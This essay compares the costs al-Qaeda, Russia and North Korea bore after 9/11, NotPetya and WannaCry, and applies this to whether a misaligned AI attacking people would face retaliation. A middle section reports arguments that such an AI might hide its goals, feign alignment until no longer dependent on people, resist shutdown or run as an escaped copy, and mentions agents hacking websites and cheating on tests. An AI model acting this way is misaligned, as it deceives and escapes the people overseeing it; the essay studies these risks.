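# Retaliation and backlash after cheap, damaging attacks by people and by AI

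## What are retaliation and backlash, and what is the argument about AI?

Retaliation is harm that a victim, or someone acting for it, deliberately does to an attacker in response, whether by force, through the courts or by economic pressure. Backlash is the wider hostile reaction, which can also hit those who sheltered or built the attacker, allied themselves with it or merely resemble it. Either can leave an attacker worse off after a cheap, damaging attack, but some attackers suffer much more than others. Al-Qaeda, the jihadist organisation led by Osama bin Laden, attacked the United States on September 11, 2001 and lost its base in Afghanistan within months. The United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya, a destructive computer attack of June 2017, but they stayed in Russia. They had still not stood trial in April 2022, when, as SC Media reported, the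 State Department offered $10 million for information about them.

Writers on AI risk similarly disagree about whether an AI system that attacked people would face effective retaliation. Some expect it would lose everything it relied on. Others think it would be as hard to reach as an officer who never leaves Russia, or would wait to attack until nobody could retaliate.

### The three attacks

On September 11, 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda members hijacked four airliners and flew three of them into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon; the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died.

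The WannaCry malware began to spread on May 12, 2017. It encrypted computers' files and demanded a ransom for them, and it disabled hundreds of thousands of machines in more than 150 countries, some of them in British hospitals, according to the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017). The United States blamed North Korea. Tom Bossert, then the president's homeland security adviser, wrote that the attack had "cost billions", according to Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017).

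NotPetya followed on June 27, 2017. It looked like ransomware but was designed to destroy data. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) attributes it to Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and puts the combined losses of a Pennsylvania hospital system, a FedEx subsidiary and an American drug maker at nearly $1 billion. Total losses were higher, because that figure leaves out the shipping company Maersk, which lost $300 million, as Axios reported in *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). No court has tested the charges against the officers.

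American officials said that the two computer attacks had endangered patients. Unlike after September 11, they did not announce a death toll, and this difference matters for what followed.

### What retaliation requires

The war in Afghanistan involved both retaliation and backlash. American air strikes and raids on al-Qaeda, which began on October 7, 2001, were retaliation for the September 11 attacks. The backlash reached the Taliban, the movement that governed most of Afghanistan and let al-Qaeda live, train and work there under its protection. The Taliban had not carried out the attacks, but it lost every major city by early December. The 9/11 Commission (2004), the official American inquiry into the attacks, records that President George W. Bush had resolved to make no distinction between terrorists and those who harboured them. Backlash can extend further, as it did to Iraq. On the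 afternoon of the attacks, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, was already inclined to strike Iraq as well as bin Laden. A White House memo a week later found no "compelling case" that Iraq had played any part, but the United States invaded it in 2003.

Before victims can retaliate, they have to establish who carried out the attack with enough confidence to act. This is called attribution. Bush named al-Qaeda before Congress nine days after September 11. Naming the attacker behind WannaCry took seven months. At the White House briefing, Bossert explained that investigators must work out who is at the keyboard and on whose behalf, and that people working for North Korea are often in other countries. His team relied on technical links to tools, methods and infrastructure that it already associated with North Korea. He preferred a late answer to a wrong one because he thought a mistake would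 have damaged America's reputation and security.

To retaliate, victims need to know the culprit and have the will to respond, meaning they are ready to bear the burdens of doing so. In December 1999 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the National Security Council, proposed striking al-Qaeda's camps in Afghanistan before the end of the year. According to the 9/11 Commission, the US government did not adopt the proposal. Less than two years later, after the 9/11 attacks, it went to war against al-Qaeda in Afghanistan.

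Reach is the ability to seize, disable or destroy what the attacker depends on. An American court has no reach over a Russian officer in Russia. Reach can be partial, as when Facebook shut down accounts that North Korean hackers were using, which interrupted their operations but left the hackers free. A victim with enough will can also build reach after an attack. In September 2001 the American military had no ready plan for eliminating al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, according to the general who had to produce one, and it took until the end of October to secure most of the bases it wanted in neighbouring countries.

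An attacker's stake is what it can lose by attacking. Al-Qaeda's stake included its Afghan safe haven. North Korea's was smaller, at least where economic pressure was concerned, because a state already under so much pressure has little more to fear from further pressure. When a reporter asked Bossert what consequence the country would face for WannaCry, he said Trump had already used "just about every lever you can use" short of starving its people.

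### Destroyed, damaged or disappointed

After an attack, the attacker may be destroyed, be harmed, or fail to get what it wanted, and these three results are easy to confuse. The 9/11 Commission wrote that the Afghan campaign did "destroy the Taliban regime and disrupt al Qaeda". Unlike the Taliban regime, al-Qaeda survived, though it was badly harmed, and in July 2004 the Commission still believed bin Laden was at large.

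Whether al-Qaeda achieved its aim is a separate question from whether it provoked retaliation. According to *Bin Laden's Catastrophic Success* (Lahoud, 2021), bin Laden hoped for a "decisive blow" that would make the United States pull its forces out of Muslim-majority countries. The United States instead retaliated by sending an army into one, so the retaliation was also what made the attack fail. An attack can also fail without retaliation. WannaCry's operators did not unlock the computers of people who paid, so the payments stopped once word spread, and Bossert doubted that North Korea had made much money. But he also doubted that money was the aim, and if the aim was havoc, as he believed, the attack worked.

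NotPetya is even harder to call a failure. In February 2018, the White House described it as part of a Russian effort to destabilise Ukraine, and the security firm ESET estimated that about 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios.

These distinctions matter because an attacker can lose more than it gains from an attack and still be alive, free and dangerous. It can also fail to achieve its aim but lose almost nothing by trying.

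### The argument that an AI attack would not pay

An AI model is a program that developers train on large amounts of data instead of writing its behaviour line by line. An AI agent is a model that takes actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as an AI that can, with little or no human oversight, plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks and affect its surroundings, for instance by creating files, acting on the web or passing work to other agents. A company might ask an agent to repair a fault in its software and let it read the code, run tests and install the fix without anyone approving each step.

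A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The misalignment can be minor, as when a model learns to cheat on a coding test because passing earned a reward. People worry most about a model that conceals a long-term aim of its own. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies. The argument about retaliation mainly concerns a system with lasting aims and some ability to plan, because only such a system would weigh the consequences of attacking.

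The argument starts from AI's dependence on people to keep it running. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, notes that people operate the power plants, replace broken parts and make the chips, which wear out in roughly five to seven years. The chip supply chain is among the most complicated ever built, and much of the knowledge needed to keep it going exists only in engineers' heads. Under present arrangements, an AI that killed everyone would therefore eventually stop running too.

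AI Impacts makes that point about an attack on all of humanity, but it is also relevant to smaller attacks. An attack that killed everyone who might retaliate would also kill the people who keep the machines running, while a smaller one would leave those people alive, frightened and in control of the electricity. The AI has computers, passwords and work to do because people trust it, and a limited attack puts all of that at risk for damage that may not advance its aims. Even operators who weren't angry could shut the system down as a precaution.

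The backlash might extend beyond the AI responsible. Developers could withdraw every copy of the same model and governments could restrict the whole technology, so one clumsy AI could spoil the prospects of more capable ones that had avoided attention. People who had agreed on little about AI would have a common enemy. There is some precedent for this. A week after September 11, the American secretary of state had spoken to 58 foreign counterparts and collected offers of help. In its strongest form, the argument is that a capable planner would foresee this backlash and avoid limited attacks.

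*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives an economist's version of the argument. It argues that a misaligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. In its opening scenario, people can impose credible sanctions on the AI. The later scenarios remove humanity's protections. In the next, the AI is too strong to punish but must compete with rival AIs for what humans produce. After that, the rivals disappear, and in the bleakest case the AI has no long-term stake in humanity's future. Retaliation protects people only in the opening scenario; in the others, their safety depends on the AI having other reasons not to harm them.

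### The opposing view

Critics of this reasoning can accept that a weak AI would be unwise to attack, because they expect a dangerous AI to wait until it is no longer weak. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI bent on preserving itself, while less powerful than humans, would find it rational to hide its goals and pretend to be aligned. If it could, it would end its dependence on people and then make sure that they could never turn it off. The prospect of retaliation would only make such an AI wait. Observers could learn little from its good behaviour in the meantime, because a trustworthy AI would behave the same way.

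AI Impacts gives a partial answer. To be sure it could manage without people, an AI would have to practise making chips and running a power grid, and people would notice that far more easily than a concealed aim. It might instead win over the workers who already have those skills, but they are numerous and scattered across the world.

People might also be unable to retaliate against a capable AI. They can cut the power to a data centre they control, but they would first have to find an escaped copy, meaning a copy of the model running on computers that its developer does not control. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that an advanced AI might resist deactivation, because being switched off would prevent it from achieving its aims, whatever they were. Even if people could retaliate, they might be unwilling to. According to the same paper, if power grids, communications and finance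 had come to rely on the AI, shutting it down might do intolerable damage to society.

Other writers doubt the public response that the argument depends on. They discuss warning shots, which are harmful AI events, short of catastrophe, that could move people to restrain AI. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* holds that the most likely results are confusion, misplaced blame and a public that gets used to such events. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an essay that accompanies a book against building superintelligence, argues that a superintelligence would give no warning, so any warning would come from a much weaker system. People might then draw the wrong lesson. For example, if a terrorist made a bioweapon with an AI's help, AI companies could present the disaster as a reason to build better defensive AI faster. The essay still allows for a harsh reaction.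 It cites the invasion of Iraq, where officials who already wanted a war used September 11 to get one, and suggests that politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence if enough of them were ready beforehand.

How long the argument against attacking can hold depends partly on how long AI will need people, and informed observers disagree widely about that. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty. Both regard full self-sufficiency as a late milestone. Lee allows that well before then, an AI could in theory run a society by directing people through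 cameras and earpieces, though he thinks it would need tens of millions of people and hopes they would refuse.

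## What did al-Qaeda lose after September 11?

Osama bin Laden expected the United States to retaliate after September 11, but he did not expect an invasion. Much of the evidence comes from his computers, which American commandos took from his house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, when they killed him in May 2011. In 2017 the CIA declassified a huge archive from the raid, and Nelly Lahoud, a political scientist, searched nearly 97,000 of the files with two research assistants. She explained in an interview for the Hoover Institution's *Al-Qaeda's Afflictions* (2022) that most held newspaper articles and other public material, but about 6,000 pages of Arabic were al-Qaeda's internal correspondence. The writers had little reason to try to impress outsiders. A month before the raid, bin Laden's chief associate reminded him to destroy the memory cards that carried their letters.

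### What bin Laden expected

Bin Laden's aims went far beyond Afghanistan. Lahoud writes that he wanted to undo the system of nation states and restore the *umma*, the worldwide community of Muslims, under a common political authority. He thought that American power protected the autocratic rulers of Muslim countries, and that once the attack had driven American troops out, jihadists could fight those rulers on equal terms.

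In CBS News' *Exposing al Qaeda's Secrets*, Lahoud explains that bin Laden thought Americans would fill the streets, as they had during the Vietnam War, and press their government to withdraw. She says al-Qaeda anticipated "a limited airstrike" as the military response.

He had reasons for thinking so. In *9/11*, an article for CNN, the journalist Peter Bergen (2016) recalls that bin Laden told the network in 1997 that America was weaker than it believed, citing its withdrawals from Vietnam, Beirut and Somalia. Al-Qaeda's own experience supported this view. After it bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, the United States fired cruise missiles at its camps and went no further.

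In October 2000 al-Qaeda bombed the USS Cole, an American destroyer, in the Yemeni port of Aden, killing 17 of the crew. According to the 9/11 Commission, bin Laden prepared for retaliation. He emptied al-Qaeda's compound at Kandahar airport, rotated between five or six houses, and sent his two most senior men to different places so that one strike could not kill all three. The United States did not retaliate, and Bill Clinton, then president, later told the Commission that the CIA and the FBI never gave him a firm enough answer about who was responsible. Al-Qaeda made a propaganda film about the bombing, with a re-enactment, and many extremists travelled to Afghanistan to train after seeing it.

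Al-Qaeda had therefore lost almost nothing by attacking an American warship, and had gained recruits. Bin Laden reportedly expected the same from September 11 on a larger scale, with more volunteers for suicide missions, bigger donations and more sympathisers willing to help. But he was judging America's will from its response to far smaller attacks. Before September 11, al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans in total.

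### The warnings he overruled

Others around him were less confident. In 2001 the Taliban's leaders cared most about their yearly offensive against the Northern Alliance, the coalition that still held part of northern Afghanistan. An attack on the United States might bring the Americans into that war just as the Taliban seemed about to win it. The 9/11 Commission found evidence that Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, at first opposed a major al-Qaeda operation against the United States that year.

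By July al-Qaeda's leaders had split. Those who reportedly agreed with Omar included finance chief Sheikh Saeed al-Masri, military commander Saif al-Adel, and Abu Hafs the Mauritanian. Mohammed Atef, the military chief, and Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who managed the plot, supported bin Laden. In late August bin Laden told al-Qaeda's governing council that a major attack was only weeks away. Most of the council reportedly objected. Bin Laden replied that Omar had no authority to stop al-Qaeda from waging jihad outside Afghanistan, and he went ahead.

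Few of the objections concerned retaliation, though. Omar's reasons were reportedly ideological, as he preferred that al-Qaeda attack Jews. Pakistan was also pressing him to keep the group from operating abroad. Abu Hafs based his objection on the Qur'an. Among the named objectors, only Saeed reportedly feared American retaliation. Atef hoped that killing Ahmed Shah Massoud, the Northern Alliance's leader, would appease the Taliban when the attack on America followed. Al-Qaeda assassins killed Massoud on September 9, and the Taliban's offensive began the next day.

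The Commission warned that its account was probably incomplete, because its sources did not know everything that al-Qaeda and the Taliban were planning. Many details come from Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, then a prisoner of the Americans. Lahoud doubts one important part of the account, and told the Hoover Institution that she has a very strong hunch that Omar approved the attack. She found in the letters that bin Laden habitually consulted others, contrary to his reputation, and had written to Omar for advice before September 11. Afterwards he and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, stayed loyal to Omar while calling other Taliban leaders insincere. This does not prove that Omar knew of the plan, but the Commission itself saw slight signs that he had accepted it by September.

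The two accounts do agree that Omar was not afraid of the United States. Lahoud cites a book by the Syrian jihadist Abu Musab al-Suri, who described a three-day meeting after the embassy bombings. Several senior Taliban had grown nervous about their guests. Omar rebuked them and asked whether men who had beaten the Russians needed to fear the Americans.

Recruits in the camps worried more. Abu'l-Walid al-Masri, an Egyptian veteran of the war against the Soviets, taught at al-Qaeda's al-Faruq camp near Kandahar. In February 2001 he gave the camp's supervisors, including bin Laden, a long list of trainees' questions. Many of the trainees feared an imminent American attack, although they clearly knew nothing of the September 11 plot, according to *Abu'l-Walid al-Masri*, a biographical sketch from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy.

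Abu'l-Walid had consistently opposed the September 11 operation. After fleeing to Iran, he spent much of 2002 condemning bin Laden's "catastrophic leadership" in articles and then in a book. He was not a neutral judge, because the two men had been at odds since 1989, when Abu'l-Walid let it be known that he would have court-martialled bin Laden and sentenced him to death over a failed assault on the Afghan city of Jalalabad. He objected to how bin Laden had fought the Americans and to the losses that followed, but he still supported violence. In December 2002 he urged bin Laden to launch an offensive against the United States from Yemen.

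Al-Suri, who had also criticised bin Laden for years, came to a similar view. His history of the jihadist movement, which he put online in 2004 and Bergen quotes, describes decades of progress that culminated in the Taliban's state, which the Americans then destroyed. Nine months after the attacks, an al-Qaeda member wrote privately to Khalid Sheikh Mohammed that "we are experiencing one setback after another". The letter is stronger evidence than the published criticism, because its writer was not trying to win an old argument in public.

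### From the ultimatum to Abbottabad

The United States first confronted the Taliban, who hosted al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. Within days of the attacks, the State Department drafted an ultimatum that gave the Taliban 24 to 48 hours to hand over bin Laden and his deputies and shut the camps. The 9/11 Commission reports that department officials did not expect the Taliban to comply and were already planning for a coalition to enter Afghanistan.

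Pakistan, which had been the Taliban's most important foreign supporter, had to choose as well. On September 13 the deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, gave its representatives seven demands. Pakistan was to let American aircraft cross and land on its territory, share intelligence, stop al-Qaeda's men at the border, cut off the Taliban's fuel and keep new recruits from reaching Afghanistan. If the Taliban went on sheltering al-Qaeda, Pakistan was to break relations. Its president, Pervez Musharraf, accepted them all the same day, though he warned that doing so would cause him trouble at home. His intelligence chief then carried the American demands to Omar, whose response was "not negative on all these points". But Omar did not give up bin Laden, and on September 20 President Bush repeated the ultimatum in public.

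On October 7, as the air strikes began, bin Laden vowed in a video, his first public statement since the attacks, that Americans would have no security until "infidel armies" left Arabia. The United States used only several hundred CIA officers and special forces soldiers on the ground. They worked with Afghan militias that already opposed the Taliban, and American aircraft supplied the firepower. The northern city of Mazar-e-Sharif fell on November 9, and the Taliban had fled Kabul by November 13. Kandahar, their southern stronghold, had fallen by early December.

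An American air strike killed Atef, one of the few senior men who had sided with bin Laden before September 11. According to letters that Lahoud read, Omar concluded that the bombing was aimed at Arabs and their families and ordered them all to leave Afghanistan. In December 2001, Afghan forces attacked al-Qaeda fighters in the caves of Tora Bora, near the Pakistani border, with only limited American support. Bin Laden, who was probably there, escaped. In March 2002, the Americans and their allies fought another large force for three weeks in the Shah-i-Kot mountains. Almost all the remaining al-Qaeda fighters then took refuge in Pakistan's frontier provinces.

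They were not safe in Pakistan either. Its police arrested some 600 people, according to the letters, and many of the fugitives died. Others moved on to Iran, among them one of bin Laden's wives and seven of his children. Sunni militants from the Baluch minority, who were fighting the Iranian government, forged papers and rented houses for them. The fugitives avoided telephones, hardly used the internet, and evaded the authorities for almost a year. Then the Iranians traced them through their Baluch helpers and locked them up.

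Lahoud rejects the view of some American commentators that al-Qaeda's presence in Iran is a sign of an alliance, and the letters she described to the Hoover Institution support her. The detainees in Iran called themselves a bargaining chip. They went on hunger strike and rioted, and some of the women developed psychological problems. One of bin Laden's sons escaped in 2008 and sent his father 15 pages about the conditions. Al-Qaeda captured an Iranian diplomat late that year, and partly because of this, Iran released most of the detainees in August 2010.

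Between 2002 and 2004, bin Laden released public statements but had no contact with his associates in al-Qaeda. When their letters resumed, the associates had to brief him on three years of events. One wrote of the "weakness, failure, and aimlessness" that had followed the Taliban's fall. By then bin Laden was planning new attacks on America, but his organisation could not carry them out. In a 2004 letter described by CBS News (2022), he proposed derailing American trains by removing 12 metres of track and listed the tools his men would need, but the plan came to nothing.

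American drones later made even ordinary life dangerous for al-Qaeda in North Waziristan, the Pakistani district where much of its leadership was hiding. One letter warned that a member should not drive his car to the mechanic. In 2010 bin Laden told his associates that al-Qaeda had to change its strategy or die as an organisation. American commandos killed him in May 2011.

### How much al-Qaeda lost

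Nobody has a full count of al-Qaeda's losses, and the available figures measure different things. The 9/11 Commission estimated that the Afghan campaign killed or captured "about a quarter" of the known leaders. In its own letters, al-Qaeda reported the arrest of 600 "brothers" in Pakistan, without specifying how many held any rank. Informed Comment's *Think Again 9/11* (2021) counts "hundreds of key operatives" arrested there, a much greater loss than the same number of ordinary fighters. Bergen wrote in 2016 that the CIA's drone campaign had killed many dozens of leaders.

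Deaths among ordinary fighters are even harder to establish. Al-Qaeda's letter writers put sensitive details, such as names and the number of fighters, in separate attachments, and the raid did not recover all of those attachments.

Al-Qaeda's loss of capability is easier to measure than its loss of people. Lahoud concludes that al-Qaeda's central organisation carried out its last attack in November 2002, when its operatives bombed a hotel in Mombasa, Kenya, and tried but failed to hit an Israeli airliner. Even those attacks depended on people who had left Afghanistan before September 11. General Joseph Votel, a former head of the American military command for the Middle East, told Lahoud that her finding surprised him and that the Americans had perhaps overestimated their enemies.

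The Hudson Institute's *How al-Qaeda Works* gives al-Qaeda more credit than Lahoud does. It cites a credible plot against several airliners in August 2006 and a bomb that nearly brought down a flight over Detroit in December 2009. These cases only partly contradict Lahoud, because neither plot succeeded and the Detroit bomber came from al-Qaeda's affiliate in Yemen. Her sources are letters to an isolated leader, some of them incomplete, and they are better evidence of what his circle knew than of everything that people attempted in al-Qaeda's name. But in both accounts, al-Qaeda went years without a successful attack in the West. According to Bergen, jihadists of every kind killed 94 people inside the United States in the fifteen years after September 11, a small fraction of the number killed that day.

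American retaliation may not have caused all of this decline. When Cole Bunzel asked Lahoud in an interview whether al-Qaeda would have fared better if the United States had spent less on fighting it, she said military practitioners were better placed to judge. The timing offers a partial answer, since al-Qaeda had already broken apart by 2004, years before the drone campaign in Pakistan peaked. Its most damaging losses came early, when it lost Afghanistan and its members had to scatter. The later strikes mostly kept it from recovering.

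### Did bin Laden want a war?

Some writers think bin Laden wanted the invasion. A 2021 op-ed in Responsible Statecraft argued that he "set a trap" that the Bush administration could not resist, and that the long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq proved his strategy brilliant. If so, he knowingly accepted al-Qaeda's losses as part of his plan.

Bin Laden's 1996 declaration of war against the Americans offers some support for this view. According to Hot Air's *How Bin Laden outsmarted the U.S. and got what he wanted* (2014), he predicted in it that an attack would draw the United States into a war. But he also predicted that the Americans would run when the fighting became hard. Brian Michael Jenkins of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, stressed this second prediction and argued that bin Laden thought the United States looked strong but would not tolerate casualties. In the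 Bangor Daily News' *The bin Laden 9/11 strategy* (2011), a columnist agreed with Jenkins that the strategy had failed but disputed his explanation. The declaration does not settle the matter, because bin Laden might have welcomed a short war that ended in a humiliating American retreat without wanting twenty years of occupation.

In early 2001, a source told American intelligence that a man he called the big instructor, probably bin Laden, often complained that the United States had not yet retaliated for the Cole bombing. The source said the man wanted an American attack and would launch something bigger if none came. This is one informant's account, and it doesn't specify what kind of American attack the man wanted. Bin Laden had spent the weeks after the bombing preparing for air strikes. He could have survived missile strikes on empty camps and gained prestige from them, as he had in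 1998.

The preparations in 2001 suggest that bin Laden again expected air strikes. Bergen found no evidence that al-Qaeda's leaders had planned for an invasion of Afghanistan; they had evacuated their training camps in case of cruise missiles. Their escape looks improvised too. Bin Laden's family reached Iran through Pakistan, using forged documents from strangers. Massoud's murder is more ambiguous evidence. It deprived the Americans of the Afghan commander who most wanted to work with them, which would make sense if bin Laden foresaw a ground war. But the Taliban wanted Massoud dead for their own reasons, and the assassins had meant to kill him in August.

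The clearest insider claim that al-Qaeda meant to provoke a war came in a 2005 interview, in which Saif al-Adel said the attacks were designed to goad the United States into serious mistakes. He named the invasion of Afghanistan as the first American reaction. But he was reportedly among the leaders who opposed the operation in 2001, and by 2005 he was in Iranian detention and had good reason to present a disaster as a plan. In a video released shortly before the 2004 American election, bin Laden similarly boasted that al-Qaeda was bleeding America into bankruptcy, but his associates' private letters from that year described al-Qaeda's own collapse.

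Al-Qaeda's leaders did not anticipate the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, according to Informed Comment, but they used it to spread their message and recruit. In 2004 some of them advised bin Laden to leave the Pakistani frontier for Iraq, where they thought God had opened a new door to jihad. Leaders who gave that advice do not seem to have planned for a long war in Afghanistan.

Abrahms (2006) points out in *Al Qaeda's Scorecard* that whether al-Qaeda succeeded depends partly on which aims one attributes to it. The wars did enormous harm to the United States and to the countries where it fought them, and an enemy who wanted only to weaken America could call that success. But bin Laden wanted American forces to leave the region. Most of them left Saudi Arabia in 2003, as he had long demanded, but the American air command for the region moved next door to Qatar. Bergen notes that the United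 States established or enlarged huge bases there and in Bahrain, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates. Provocation may work for other groups, but the evidence that bin Laden planned to provoke a war is thin and mostly dates from after the war had begun.

### What "destroyed" means for al-Qaeda

The campaign destroyed al-Qaeda's base in Afghanistan, which Bergen calls the best it ever had, and the group did without it for almost twenty years. The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021. Al-Qaeda had not counted on the Taliban's return to help it. Its leaders complained as early as 2004 that American money had won over most of the Taliban, and in 2010 Zawahiri warned bin Laden that the Taliban were ready for a deal with the United States that would leave al-Qaeda powerless. The Taliban signed an agreement with Washington in February 2020. They have mostly kept silent about al-Qaeda in public, and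 have at times denied that any of its members had been in Afghanistan since 2001.

Zawahiri, who had led al-Qaeda since bin Laden's death, was nevertheless living in Kabul in summer 2022, when an American drone killed him. The strike led New England Public Media (2022) to ask whether al-Qaeda had recovered after all. The United States still thought its leader worth killing. But the strike also showed that al-Qaeda had regained only part of what it lost in 2001. Zawahiri could live in the Afghan capital under a friendly government, but the Americans could still reach him there a year after their last soldiers had left.

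The central organisation survived, but much reduced. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Cracks in the Foundation*, a study of splits in the leadership from 1989 to 2006, attributes this decline partly to the "unanticipated ferocity" of the American response and partly to al-Qaeda's own leaders, who had always preferred inspiring a wider movement to building an effective military organisation. The men who remained were those who managed the brand. Iran continued to hold some senior figures after 2010. Bunzel says it let several of them leave in a 2015 prisoner exchange, and that most of those went to Syria, where American drones killed them.

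The wider movement grew. Al-Qaeda had no affiliates in 2001, but from 2003 it acquired branches in Yemen, Iraq, North Africa and elsewhere. Lahoud thinks the attack itself drew them. Because al-Qaeda had hit the United States on its own soil, groups that took its name could expect more publicity, recruits and perhaps money. These groups did not know how weak al-Qaeda was, because its leaders kept that secret. The affiliates were a lifeline for those leaders, who could not mount international operations of their own at the time.

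Bin Laden could not control al-Qaeda's affiliates. He relied on couriers, and his orders arrived late or not at all. When the North African branch was holding several French hostages and believed that France had agreed to some of its demands, bin Laden publicly threatened to have the hostages killed unless France left Afghanistan. The branch's leaders learned of the threat from the news. By 2010 he was complaining that the affiliates' indiscriminate killing had repelled the Muslim public, and he wanted them to sign an agreement not to carry out attacks or release statements without permission. Zawahiri could not control the affiliates either. Brookings' *How Zawahiri Lost al Qaeda* describes how the Iraqi branch openly defied him over Syria while two others feuded in Africa. The Iraqi branch became the Islamic State, al-Qaeda's greatest rival.

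The Americans deprived al-Qaeda of its base for two decades and crippled the central organisation without ending it, while the movement spread. That spread would have been only limited comfort to bin Laden, because he wanted jihadists everywhere to concentrate on driving out the United States, and the affiliates preferred to fight their own governments. In 2022 Bunzel estimated that the affiliates were devoting at most 1% of their resources to attacking America.

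## What did NotPetya and WannaCry cost the states behind them?

Russia and North Korea lost far less than al-Qaeda did. Western governments publicly blamed them and sanctioned some of their officers and organisations, and American prosecutors charged nine men they could not arrest. Nobody bombed their headquarters or tried to overthrow their governments, although NotPetya alone did an estimated $10 billion of damage. Both states kept hacking. By one count, North Korean hackers stole more cryptocurrency in the first ten months of 2026 than in the previous nine years combined.

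### The response to NotPetya

The White House blamed the Russian military for NotPetya on February 15, 2018, seven and a half months after the attack, and promised "international consequences". Britain named Russia the same day, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand made similar statements, according to The Cipher Brief's *Sanctions for NotPetya*. Lord Ahmad, a British Foreign Office minister, said naming Russia showed that Britain and its allies would not tolerate malicious cyber activity, according to the Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*. Russia's embassy in London replied that the accusation was "not backed by any evidence", according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018).

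The Cipher Brief argued that these statements would do more harm than good if nothing followed, because Russia and other countries would expect only "a strongly worded memo" in response to future attacks. It suggested economic sanctions, expelling diplomats and businesses, excluding Russia from international sport and restricting its use of the internet. It called for penalties that would hurt without risking escalation with a nuclear power, a risk the United States had not faced when it attacked the Taliban.

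The United States imposed sanctions a month later, on March 15, but NotPetya was only one of the reasons. The sanctions covered five organisations and 19 people, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections*. Three of the organisations and 13 of the people were sanctioned for interfering in American elections. The others were the FSB, Russia's domestic security service; the GRU; and six people who worked for the GRU.

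Most of those penalties repeated earlier ones. The United States had already sanctioned the GRU and four of the six officials in December 2016, six months before NotPetya. Those sanctions evidently had not stopped the GRU from launching the attack, and it is hard to see how repeating them could have hurt it much.

The European Union imposed sanctions on July 30, 2020, three years after NotPetya. It had no legal means to do so until May 2019, when it adopted a framework for sanctions against cyber-attacks. This was the first time it used the framework. EEAS's *EU imposes the first ever sanctions against cyber-attacks* (2020), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, announced measures against six people and three organisations over several attacks, including NotPetya and WannaCry. For NotPetya, the EU listed Unit 74455 under its official name, the Main Centre for Special Technologies.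 EEAS added that such sanctions are different from holding a foreign state responsible, so the EU could penalise a unit of the Russian army without formally blaming Russia.

A federal grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six of the unit's officers, aged 27 to 35, on October 15, 2020, and prosecutors published the charges four days later. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that four of them wrote parts of NotPetya and that the other two worked on different operations by the unit, including attempts to break into the networks of Georgia's parliament and the Winter Olympics. It charged all six with the same seven counts, one of which carries up to 27 years in prison.

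Just Security's *The Latest GRU Indictment* (2020) points out that governments or private researchers had already publicly attributed every operation in the indictment to the GRU. The indictment mostly added details, such as which officers wrote which pieces of malware and which of them celebrated when NotPetya spread.

### The response to WannaCry

The United States took about as long to name North Korea as the state behind WannaCry as it did to name Russia for NotPetya. Tom Bossert offered little prospect of punishment when he announced the attribution to North Korea on December 19, 2017, but he thought it was important to name the country "to let them know that it's them and we know it's them", as Fortune (2017) reported. The most immediate action against the hackers came from private companies. Microsoft and Facebook had disrupted them the week before, according to WHYY's *US short of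 options to punish North Korea for WannaCry cyberattack*.

American prosecutors filed a complaint against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, on June 8, 2018, and kept it secret until September 6. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged in Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyberattacks* alleges that he belonged to the hacking team behind WannaCry. It also accuses the team of destroying data at Sony Pictures in 2014, in revenge for a comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader, and of stealing $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. Park had worked for more than a decade at Chosun Expo, a front company with offices in North Korea and China that also did programming for paying customers worldwide. The Treasury sanctioned Park and the company the day the charges became public.

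The EU's July 2020 sanctions also covered Chosun Expo, as Alston & Bird's *EU Announces First Sanctions under EU Cyber Sanctions Regime* explains. On February 17, 2021, American prosecutors published a wider indictment filed in December. The indictment added two defendants, Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il, and accused all three men of belonging to North Korean military intelligence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *3 North Korean Military Hackers Indicted in Wide-Ranging Scheme to Commit Cyber-attacks*. Prosecutors said the conspirators had tried to steal or extort more than $1.3 billion.

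The table shows how long after each attack these measures came.

| Measure | NotPetya (June 27, 2017) | WannaCry (May 12, 2017) |
|---|---|---|
| US attribution | February 15, 2018 (7½ months) | December 19, 2017 (7 months) |
| US sanctions | March 15, 2018 (8½ months) | September 6, 2018 (almost 16 months) |
| EU sanctions | July 30, 2020 (37 months) | July 30, 2020 (38½ months) |
| First US charges made public | October 19, 2020 (almost 40 months) | September 6, 2018 (almost 16 months) |
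| Wider US indictment made public | None | February 17, 2021 (45 months) |

Seven months after September 11, by contrast, the United States had already driven the Taliban from power and al-Qaeda from its camps.

### What charges and sanctions do to people who stay at home

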